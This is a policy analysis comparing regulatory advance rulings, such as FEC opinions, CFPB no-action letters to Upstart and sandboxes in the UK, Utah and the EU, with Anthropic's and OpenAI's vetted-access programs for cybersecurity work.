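When an advisory opinion fails to get four votes at the FEC, the commission's lawyers send the requester a letter saying that it was unable to approve an opinion. Revolution Messaging received such a letter after asking whether small political ads on mobile phones could leave out the usual disclaimers. The commission neither allowed the plan nor forbade it. The firm's lawyer, Joe Sandler, complained of "risk and uncertainty that doesn't need to be there".

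A tie can still help the requester. The FEC also needs four votes to open an investigation, so if three commissioners think a plan is lawful, the others can't proceed against it. The law firm blog Inside Political Law called a tie almost a win. But the requester gets no immunity, and the commission has five years to seek civil penalties, during which its membership can change. A cautious requester might well give up the plan.

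The commission can also later answer a question it left unresolved. On May 1, 2024, it closed a request about a web platform for political donations without reaching agreement. It approved an opinion on a very similar platform on April 30, 2025, according to its list. That was also the last day it issued any opinions. It had issued at least 13 in 2024 and six in the first four months of 2025.

The commission then lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, according to a court notice (FEC, 2026). Two commissioners remain, and an opinion needs four votes. The statute still sets a 60-day deadline, so staff ask requesters to waive it. In September 2025 the FEC published a request from the Coolidge Reagan Foundation, which wants to know whether it may give campaigns free legal help. In February 2026 staff asked the foundation for an extension until one business day after the second open meeting that follows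 the return of a quorum (FEC, *AO 2025-08 (Coolidge Reagan Foundation) extension of time*, 2026). The foundation's lawyer, Dan Backer, had told the Center for Public Integrity in 2014 that asking for an advisory opinion was "pointless, public and expensive".

Few others have requested an opinion. The first request numbered for 2026 became public only on July 24, in the middle of a congressional election year, according to the FEC's *Week of July 20* (2026). People seem to have stopped asking because the commission lacked a quorum and couldn't answer. A source named Petersen told the news site NOTUS to expect several requests almost as soon as a quorum returned.

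The FEC may soon regain its quorum. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on December 7, 2026, that the Senate would probably confirm two Republican nominees that evening. They would bring the commission to four members, so every opinion would need the votes of all four, two Republicans and two Democrats. The new commission would inherit more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit.

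The old opinions stayed in effect throughout, so a canvassing group could rely on the Texas opinion in 2026 even though nobody could issue a new one. One advantage of formal precedent is that it keeps protecting people when the ruling body is short of staff, deadlocked or shut. If a ruling protects only the person who requested it, newcomers have no protection until somebody can answer their own requests.

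### Guidance that outsiders can't rely on

The health inspector general's office (HHS OIG) publishes its opinions for information only. Under its rule (Federal Register, 1998), an opinion protects only the party that requested it, even if someone else's conduct appears similar. This is because whether a payment is a kickback depends partly on its purpose, and two identical contracts can have different purposes.

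Lawyers read the opinions anyway, mainly to find out which safeguards the office wants. For example, drug companies fund many of the charities that help patients pay for expensive drugs, and a company that could steer its donation to its own customers would in effect be paying them to buy its drug. The office approved a series of these charities on similar conditions, which barred donors from influencing who got help or finding out how their money affected sales. Those conditions became the working standard for both charities and donors.

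The office modified several of these opinions after it issued stricter guidance in 2014, and in November 2017 it rescinded a 2006 opinion for a charity called Caring Voice Coalition. It found that the charity had provided at least one donor with data that could link donations to prescriptions for the donor's drugs, contrary to what the charity had told the office. The charity stopped offering financial help in 2018, so patients who had done nothing wrong lost their support. One donor, United Therapeutics, paid $210 million in December 2017 to settle claims that it had used the charity to pay kickbacks.

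The office took 11 years to rescind the opinion. The case is a warning for AI access programs because the approved conditions were sensible and the weak point was the requester's account of the facts.

Bribery opinions can also become templates, though there are few of them. In 2008 the oil services company Halliburton wanted to bid for a British competitor but couldn't inspect its books properly before the purchase. The Justice Department said it didn't intend to prosecute Halliburton for the target's earlier bribes if Halliburton finished investigating the riskiest areas within 90 days of the purchase and the rest within 180. Halliburton lost the bid, but lawyers began to use the timetable as a benchmark for other acquisitions, even though under the department's rules an opinion doesn't apply to anyone who didn't join the request.

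## The US consumer finance bureau's letters on AI lending

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal lending law, has issued an advance ruling on an AI system. In September 2017, its staff gave a no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending platform whose machine-learning model helps decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Upstart was the only company to receive a letter under the policy the Bureau adopted in 2016. The Bureau has since changed its policy on letters four times, so the case also helps in judging how reliable a promise is after the officials who made it have left.

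### The legal doubt

By 2017 Upstart's platform had arranged more than 80,000 loans, worth over $1 billion in total. Its model combined ordinary credit data with information such as the applicant's school, degree and job. Upstart argued that this helped people with short credit histories, whom conventional credit scores tend to underrate.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. At the time, the Bureau read the act as also covering disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group and the lender lacks a good enough business reason, or could have met the same need with less disparity. A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still disadvantage a protected group, for example by favoring graduates of colleges that few Black students attend.

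Upstart wrote in its *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) that the general principles were clear enough, but that it didn't know how much testing and correction would satisfy them. Testing each variable separately wouldn't help much, because the model weighs them in combination. The model and the pool of applicants would also keep changing, so whether the lending was lawful depended partly on facts that didn't exist yet when the bureau's staff had to answer.

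Upstart added that the uncertainty had made it hard to raise money and had made the company wary of marketing more widely or adding products. It had good reason to stress this, since the 2016 policy required applicants to show that legal uncertainty was holding the product back. Even if the complaint was accurate, the uncertainty had led Upstart to limit its growth but not to abandon its loans, which it had offered since 2014.

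### A promise in exchange for data

The CFPB (2017) wrote that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but staff did not rule that the model was lawful. The promise applied only to Upstart and lasted three years, though staff could revoke it at any time for any reason. But the official who signed it was well placed to keep it, being in charge of supervision, enforcement and fair lending.

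In return, Upstart agreed to keep testing the model for discrimination and to tell the Bureau before new variables became eligible for use. It also sent required quarterly reports on the applications it received, how it decided them, and whether the model widened access to credit. A confidential plan set out the details, so other lenders couldn't learn how much testing or how small a disparity had satisfied the Bureau's staff.

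After about 22 months, the Bureau published some results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and interest on approved loans was 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23–29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group that Upstart tested. The tests showed no disparities that called for further analysis under the confidential plan. However, Upstart ran the comparison itself, against a hypothetical model it had built, and the Bureau did not replicate it.

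Gains for every group don't rule out discrimination. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 25% more applicants from each group. The rates rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The Black approval rate is still three-fifths of the white rate, but the gap has grown from 20 to 25 percentage points. Upstart tested whether its model produced greater disparities than the traditional one, so a model that reproduced an old disparity would pass. In this example, the result depends on whether the tester measures the ratio or the gap.

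Around the time of Upstart's stock market listing in December 2020, several nonprofits raised concerns about its model's use of an applicant's university (CFPB, 2025). Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. These disparities don't prove a violation, because a lender may be able to justify them. The monitor and the company couldn't agree on how to assess compliance, and the monitor ended the relationship.

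The first letter also left open what test results would suggest an unjustified disparity. When Upstart (2020) applied for a second letter, it complained that regulators still declined to establish this. After three years of reports, the Bureau had a great deal of data, but other lenders had no standard to follow.

### Why only one company got a letter

In 2016 the Bureau expected one to three actionable applications a year and designed the policy to produce no more than three letters. Even the low estimate implies about three applications by December 2018, but the Bureau had issued only one letter by then. The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) attributed a "low level of interest" to the burden of applying.

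Applying was a heavy burden, as an application had 15 parts. The company had to show a "substantial" benefit to consumers and "substantial" legal uncertainty, compare the product's risks with those of competing products, and show that it complied with other federal and state laws. It also had to disclose any actual or threatened investigation or lawsuit that involved the product or a similar one, including cases against business partners. A company with a doubtful product would therefore have been reporting its troubles to an enforcement agency. The same problem probably also discourages companies from requesting opinions on foreign bribery.

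Companies got limited protection in return. A letter did not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. The Bureau also expected letters about unfair, deceptive or abusive practices to be especially rare, although one trade association commented that most of the Bureau's enforcement actions relied on its power over such practices. In the decision model, this means that applying took a lot of effort and reduced risk only slightly. Upstart may have applied when others with similar models didn't because it also needed to reassure investors.

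### The 2019 revision

In September 2019, under new leadership, the Bureau made letters easier to get and harder to revoke. It dropped both "substantial" tests and most of the disclosures, and aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. Trade associations could now apply for provisional letters on behalf of their members, though the Bureau would still assess each member before covering it. The Bureau itself issued the letters, so that one group of staff couldn't easily reverse what another had promised.

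| | 2016 policy | 2019 policy | January 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Staff | The Bureau | The Bureau's director |
| Duration | Applicants had to propose any limits | Unlimited by default | Two years |
| Reporting | Regular data on effects expected | Material changes and unexpected results | Material changes and unexpected results |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any reason | Necessary or appropriate to the policy's purposes, such as a breach of terms | Much the same, plus automatic loss if the product materially changed |
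| Competitors | Could apply separately | Could also apply through a trade association | Invited by the Bureau, which would not approve a single firm |
| In force | February 2016 to September 2019 | September 2019 to September 2022 | January to May 2025 |

The Bureau issued its first letter under the new policy on the day it announced the policy, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Issues New Policies Intended to Foster Innovation* (2019). But demand stayed modest. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counts ten letters "or other similar orders" from the office that ran the program. At least one of the ten was a sandbox approval, so the office issued at most nine letters in three years. That is about the maximum rate set in the 2016 policy, and far below the SEC's "scores" of letters a year, which the Bureau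 had held up as a model.

Easier terms therefore seem to have helped, but we can't tell how much. The Bureau changed the cost, the protection and the range of eligible products all at once, and its new leaders were also keener to approve applications.

### Letters as a marketing signal

Consumer groups opposed nearly every part of the 2019 revision. They argued that a letter could change how the law applied without the public process required for a new regulation, and that a letter to a trade association might cover an entire market. They also objected that a letter about unfair or deceptive practices would look like official approval, even though the harm might only appear later. A group of state attorneys general largely agreed.

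The Bureau replied that declining to enforce a rule against one company leaves the rule unchanged, and that it could still bring a case against another company for breaking it. This is a fair answer to the charge that the letters rewrite the law, but it strengthens the complaint about favoritism, because the recipient's competitors could still face enforcement.

A group of trade associations sought broader relief, asking the Bureau to affirm in each letter that the product was lawful and to encourage courts and other regulators to defer to it. Some commenters argued that group applications would let small banks take part, and an academic thought they could help similar competitors get consistent treatment. The Bureau accepted group applications but refused to state legal conclusions in letters. It directed companies that wanted stronger protection to its sandbox and planned a separate program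 for legal interpretations.

The main evidence that the letters act as a signal is the CFPB's 2025 account of Upstart. The CFPB wrote that other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and outside observers seem to have taken the letter as an endorsement. The CFPB renewed the letter on November 30, 2020. Upstart's shares began trading on December 16, at an initial valuation of $1.88 billion, and in 2021 its platform made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

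This sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused the growth. Upstart had already arranged $1 billion in loans before the first letter, and companies start preparing for a stock listing long before the final two weeks. The Bureau was also justifying stricter rules at the time, and the only source it cited for the observers' interpretation was a 2021 Harvard Business School paper. Still, Upstart had said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was discouraging investors, so the letter very likely helped.

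Disclaimers did little to prevent this. Upstart had promised not to claim that the Bureau endorsed its product, but a company can keep that promise and still benefit, because the Bureau publishes the letter. Keeping letters secret would favor well-connected advisers, as it did with private tax rulings. Giving competitors the same ruling seems more promising, since people can infer little about a company from a letter that everyone can get.

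### How Upstart's letter ended

Upstart's letter covered the model the company had described to the Bureau, but by 2020 Upstart had released nine major versions in six years. In 2022 it applied to modify the letter so that it could make another large change to the model. The Bureau said it didn't have enough time to review the implications. Upstart then asked the Bureau to end the letter so that it could make the change sooner, and the Bureau ended it on June 8. The Congressional Research Service says the Bureau rescinded the letter, which is true of the order but omits that Upstart requested it.

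By then Upstart evidently valued speed more than protection. An AI provider would face the same difficulty if its rulings covered only one version of a researcher's tool or one exact test plan. It could let researchers make minor changes after notifying it and review only changes that affect the risk, but someone would have to define "minor" in advance.

The Bureau ended the whole policy on September 30, 2022. It had concluded that the letters failed to promote innovation that benefited consumers and that the process lacked transparency and public participation. The ICBA (2022), a trade group for community banks, had supported the program as a framework for innovation.

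### The 2025 replacement and its withdrawal

The Bureau introduced a much stricter policy on January 10, 2025, days before a new president took office. An applicant had to show that its product addressed an unmet consumer need. The Bureau would publish the application for 60 days of comment and invite competitors to apply on the same topic. Recipients could not advertise their letters. The Bureau would generally refuse applications from outside counsel who were former Bureau lawyers. It also would not consider companies that were under investigation or had faced an enforcement action over consumer finance law in the past five years.

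These conditions addressed most of the complaints about favoritism, but they gave companies less reason to apply. The first applicant would do the legal work and reveal its plans, and its competitors could share the result. The ban on former Bureau lawyers would reduce insider advantage, but it would rule out some of the people who best understood the process. Excluding companies under investigation makes more sense to me, because it stops them from using a request to delay an enforcement case.

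On May 12, 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the letter policy among them. The policy had lasted four months, and the comment period alone would have taken up half of that time. The Bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but Holland & Knight (2025) reported that it would reissue guidance only if the guidance was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance.

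The Bureau then removed the legal doubt behind Upstart's letter, at least from its own rules. In a regulation adopted in April 2026 and in force since July 21, it took the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes this as a first in nearly 50 years. The regulation gives every lender more than the letter gave Upstart, without requiring them to ask for it or report any data.

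These changes may not last, however. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States are also acting on their own. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen enforcement against lending discrimination (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

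### What a promise is worth when policy changes

The Bureau's reversals seem to have hurt future applicants more than the company that already held a letter. Upstart kept its protection through two changes of leadership, and the Bureau's 2025 account mentions no action against it over loans made under the letter. However, Upstart couldn't count on a timely answer when it needed a modification, and new companies had no assurance that there would be a procedure at all.

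A letter is therefore most valuable to a company that can earn back its investment before the letter expires. Upstart's loans ran for three or five years, so many borrowers would still be repaying after a three-year promise lapsed. The 2025 policy dealt with this better than the 2017 letter. If the Bureau ended a letter early, it would generally not punish conduct the letter had covered, unless the company had harmed consumers by breaking the terms or the Bureau had issued the letter unlawfully. But only the Bureau made this promise, so a state or a borrower could still sue.

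Congress could make such promises more durable by writing the program into law, as the Congressional Research Service suggests and as Congress did for election opinions. AI providers can't offer protection by statute, and they can rewrite a usage policy faster than an agency can replace a regulation. But they could commit by contract to a fixed term for each approval and agree not to penalize researchers for work done while it was in force.

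## Regulatory sandboxes for finance and AI

Upstart gave up its letter because its model changed faster than the Bureau could review the changes. A regulatory sandbox suits a changing product better because the authority watches the product in use and can adjust the terms as it learns. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepted the first applicants to its sandbox in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

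### How a trial runs

Utah runs a sandbox for AI products, and the *Regulatory Relief Process* from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the steps for health companies. A company starts with an informal conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages. If that goes well, it writes a second proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages, on what the product does, how the company will introduce it and what could go wrong. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience read the second proposal. The company also provides a demonstration copy of the product, which the office's staff try to break. The office and the company then negotiate an agreement, which the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign.

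To be admitted under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company must show that it has the skill and money to run the trial, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it can monitor and limit the risks. The trial must also be no larger or longer than those risks justify.

The agreement is the test plan. It specifies how many people may use the product, which rule the state is relaxing, what safeguards the company must keep running and what it must tell users. The state may grant an exemption, cap penalties, or give the company a period, such as 30 days, to fix a violation before any penalty applies, but patients can still sue. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time for any reason. During the trial, the company sends the office data every month and publishes a report every quarter. By the end of the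 eleventh month it writes up the results, and it can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

A sandbox is more useful than a single ruling when the answer depends on facts nobody has yet, such as how often software would renew a prescription that a doctor would have stopped. It is a poor way to settle what a term means, because testing would not show who the "system owner" of a pacemaker is.

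Utah's statute, as amended in 2026, provides for a "joint interpretation agreement" that clarifies how a state law applies to an AI product. This is close to an advance ruling, but it comes with the sandbox's conditions. A company that only wants to know what a rule means must still show that it could afford to run a trial, and the clarification expires after three years at most, even if the rule has not changed.

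### Who gets into the UK sandbox

The FCA admitted companies in cohorts until 2021, and now accepts applications at any time. The figures below come from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), except the percentages, which are calculated from those figures. The table omits January to March 2024, for which the FCA gives no separate count.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
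|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
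| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA accepted 166 of the 501 applications to the seven cohorts, or about a third. The acceptance rates for the later cohorts are probably much higher than they look, because the FCA lists a company as accepted only once it starts testing, and some recent applicants were still waiting for a decision. A refusal doesn't mean the FCA considers the product unlawful, so the table can't show how many legitimate projects the FCA turned away.

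According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, the regulator accepted 48% of 370 applications from AI companies across its innovation services, compared with 34% of all applications.

Some of these companies may want resources more than legal answers. In October 2025 the FCA and the chipmaker Nvidia began admitting firms to a "Supercharged Sandbox", which offers computing power and data for AI experiments, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. The FCA reports that it drew 132 applications in the year to March 2026, almost as many as the ordinary sandbox.

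### Does admission help companies, or do strong companies get in?

Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche (2022) studied how much money companies raised before and after entering the UK sandbox. According to Hellmann and colleagues, who cite the study, entry was associated with a higher probability of raising funds and an increase of about 15% in the average amount raised.

Such a gain may occur because the trial removes legal doubts that had kept investors away, because the regulator's advice improves the product, or because investors treat admission as a mark of quality, as they seem to have done with Upstart's letter. The FCA says it doesn't pick winners, but companies told the consulting firm Deloitte that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. A comparison of the same companies before and after entry can't separate these explanations. The gain may also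 partly reflect timing, if companies tend to apply when they are nearly ready to launch and would have raised money soon anyway.

Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate selection into the sandbox from what happens after entry. They randomly paired companies from the first five cohorts with fast-growing start-ups from the same industry and founding year that had never entered the sandbox. This left 46 pairs for comparing company size and 38 for comparing fundraising, with data from up to three years before and after entry.

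The sandbox companies were stronger on several measures. They had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 at the matched companies, and raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8%. But they did not raise capital more often after entering the sandbox. Their rate fell from 19.6% of quarters to 16.2%, and after adjustments the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The authors conclude that the sandbox mostly screens for better companies.

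That conclusion is reasonable, but the study is small. It estimates a fall of 1.4 percentage points per quarter after entry. Judging by the published statistics, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, and a rise of 6 points would be a large benefit to companies that started at about 20%. The study therefore neither confirms nor really contradicts Cornelli's result. A comparison with applicants whom the FCA had only just rejected would reveal more about the effect of admission. Hellmann and colleagues drew their comparison group from start-ups in general, most of which had presumably never applied.

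They also examined the effects on companies outside the sandbox, which matter more for precedent. When a company entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of its industry's start-ups raised money after a year. They suggest that other companies copy what the regulator has accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement.

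If this explanation is right, a sandbox can reduce chilling among companies that never apply to it. But the evidence is thin, because the study covers only 23 industries in its analysis of new companies and 18 in its analysis of fundraising, and the fundraising effect was clear in just one of the four later quarters examined. The FCA may also have admitted companies from industries that were about to grow for other reasons.

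### The EU's deadline

EU member states must open AI sandboxes before most of the rules that companies would use them to understand take effect. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025.

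The same amendment postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, its companies will have four months to join, run a trial and act on the results before those obligations apply. Until then, protection from the Act's fines, the main attraction for sandbox participants, covers relatively little.

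The EU-wide sandbox that the AI Office may run looks more relevant to powerful models. The amendment gives the office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also requires the office to give smaller companies priority. That should widen access, but most companies that train the most powerful models are large.

### Utah's participants

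By late 2026, Utah had named at least seven companies with agreements. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists the first two in the table below, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the other five.

| Company | What its AI does |
|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Supports teenagers' mental health through an app that schools can offer |
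| Dentacor | Helps diagnose specific dental conditions |
| Doctronic | Renews existing prescriptions for common medicines |
| Legion Health | Renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric medicines |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels |
| Expect Fitness | Screens symptoms and provides physical therapy exercises |

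The total is probably higher. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October, and *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) lists University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organizations with new contracts. Some of these may already be in the table.

Demand for this procedure is strong even though it is laborious. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for Utah's medical board, state officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. By contrast, the US consumer finance bureau's letters attracted few companies, even after it eased the terms. A likely reason is that a health company in Utah can't go ahead without approval if state rules reserve the task for a licensed professional. Companies apply in large numbers when they need an answer before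 they can act, as they did with notification under the old European competition law.

Doctronic's trial has caused the most trouble. Its agreement, which initially ran from October 2025 to October 2026, covers nearly 200 medicines. At first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. If the software meets its benchmarks, the office can let it send renewals directly. The state's Medical Licensing Board objected to letting it do so. In April 2026, officials complained that the board had acted outside its public meetings, but promised to involve it more (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). In July the board still wanted the trial stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). A working group of the board now reviews new health proposals before the state approves them.

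According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other, and the software generally erred on the side of caution. The results are encouraging, but the officials presenting them were defending their own program, and an independent evaluation had only just started.

The office also tightened the benchmark. Originally Doctronic could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so a group of medicines with few prescriptions could have advanced almost untested. Now it needs 250 within each group. But 250 is still a small sample for detecting rare mistakes. Even if the doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, which would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

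### Texas and the federal proposal

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandbox frameworks, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. Texas's law took effect in January 2026 and allows trials of up to 36 months, the same maximum as Utah's. A framework alone is not evidence of who applies or what happens in a trial.

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill a mechanism for broad deregulation. The length of the waivers gives this criticism some force. A one-year trial can show whether a rule is needed, but after ten years without the rule, a company will have built its business around the exemption, while its competitors will have spent those years complying.

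### How one trial shapes the next

Utah's office says that an agreement with one company "grants nothing to anyone else", but it publishes each agreement with the company's long proposal, minus trade secrets, so the next applicant can see what the state accepted. The Utah Department of Commerce explained Legion Health's agreement by comparing it with Doctronic's. Legion's list of medicines was much narrower, but both agreements excluded controlled substances and began with human review. Nolla Health, whose software can start new treatments, got a stricter version of the same design: two doctors must approve every prescription at first. The early agreements have evidently become a template, which makes them informal precedent.

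The EU gives later applicants less information. Under the AI Act, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did in the sandbox and what both sides learned. Other regulators must take the report positively into account when they assess whether the product complies. But the report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. The company has little reason to give competitors a compliance guide that it spent months producing, so they may have to pay advisers who have seen several such reports. American tax lawyers built their private libraries of rulings under similar conditions.

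Publishing exit reports would help, though they are harder to reuse than a ruling on what a term means. An exit report shows only that one product performed acceptably with certain users under close supervision. A competitor's software may make different mistakes, so the useful part is often the method, such as which errors to count and how many cases to review.

A trial can also lead to a general law, so that later companies don't have to apply. After its early agreement with ElizaChat, Utah passed a law in 2025 that sets standards for every mental health chatbot. The office supported that law and considers it a defined path for companies that want to offer such tools, but doesn't say how much the trial contributed to it.

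### New products, not risky uses of models

All seven Utah companies in the table want to offer a new service to customers or patients. Some of their products may well run on general-purpose models, and the office looks for ways to make the products fail. But none of these trials addresses whether a person should get a model's help with something an attacker would also want to do.

The rules partly explain this. Utah's sandbox is open to individuals, but they must have customers or intended customers in the state, and the researcher with the medical device has none. Even if the state admitted the researcher, it could relax only its own rules, not the AI provider's usage policy or federal law. The office is also less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do great harm or harm that is hard to undo, and these include many of the uses that worry AI providers most.

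A provider could still use part of this design by letting the researcher start with one device disconnected from any network, having a specialist review each step, and reducing supervision if all goes well. The reviews would be harder than checking acne prescriptions, where doctors can usually agree on the right cream, because security specialists may disagree about whether an exploit does more than is needed to confirm a vulnerability.

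Gradually reducing supervision also assumes that past behavior predicts future behavior. That assumption is fair for prescription software, as long as the company doesn't change it and the patients stay similar. It is much less safe for people, because someone who plans to misuse a model has good reason to behave well until reviews become less frequent.

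## Clearance for cybersecurity work at Anthropic and OpenAI

The access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI vet people, whereas a sandbox tests a product. Those who pass can use powerful models for security work that the models' safeguards would otherwise block. Both programs have grown quickly since early 2026, and approval can take days, while a tax ruling takes months. But neither program rules on individual projects, and Anthropic moved further from doing so when it reorganized its program in October 2026.

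### Anthropic's tiers

Most software developers don't need approval, because anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers for people whose work is interrupted by the models' safeguards. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and validating suspected vulnerabilities. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organization's systems to find their weak points, which includes writing exploits. Specialized Access extends this work to critical systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

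An applicant signs in to a web portal, describes their security work and proves who they are. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. The account security rules become stricter on December 15, 2026, presumably because anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its relaxed safeguards.

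The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A security testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security program and that its testers are qualified. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

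Impostors would struggle to fake this evidence, but capable newcomers don't have it. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, however strong their record.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each of those applicants in depth with the US government. Earlier in October, Anthropic had aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. An organization that asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits.

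Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the program so it can look for misuse, and people review the requests that its automated systems flag. Some organizations with an existing exemption don't have to let it keep their data. Members can use their access for their own organization's security, and for independent bug bounty work that follows the bounty program's rules. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. It can remove members who sell an unapproved service.

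### OpenAI from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began its program as a pilot in February 2026. The company's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how individuals verified their identity and how a smaller group of researchers and teams could ask for an invitation to use more permissive models. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced the first of several models that it had trained to refuse security work less often.

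OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May: the ordinary model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a special model for tasks such as authorized penetration testing. In June the company let vetted security vendors build the version with looser safeguards into the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August it reorganized the levels that require approval into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and testing.

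Applicants for either tier may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI then considers identity checks, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. OpenAI doesn't publish a target decision time.

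| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability validation | Identity check and a description of the work | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Credentials or past work, and stricter account security | Two weeks, currently longer |
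| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure | Authority to test such systems, and a reason the lower tier is not enough | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Identity or organization check, and a security key for individuals | None published |
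| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Review of the organization and its intended work | None published |

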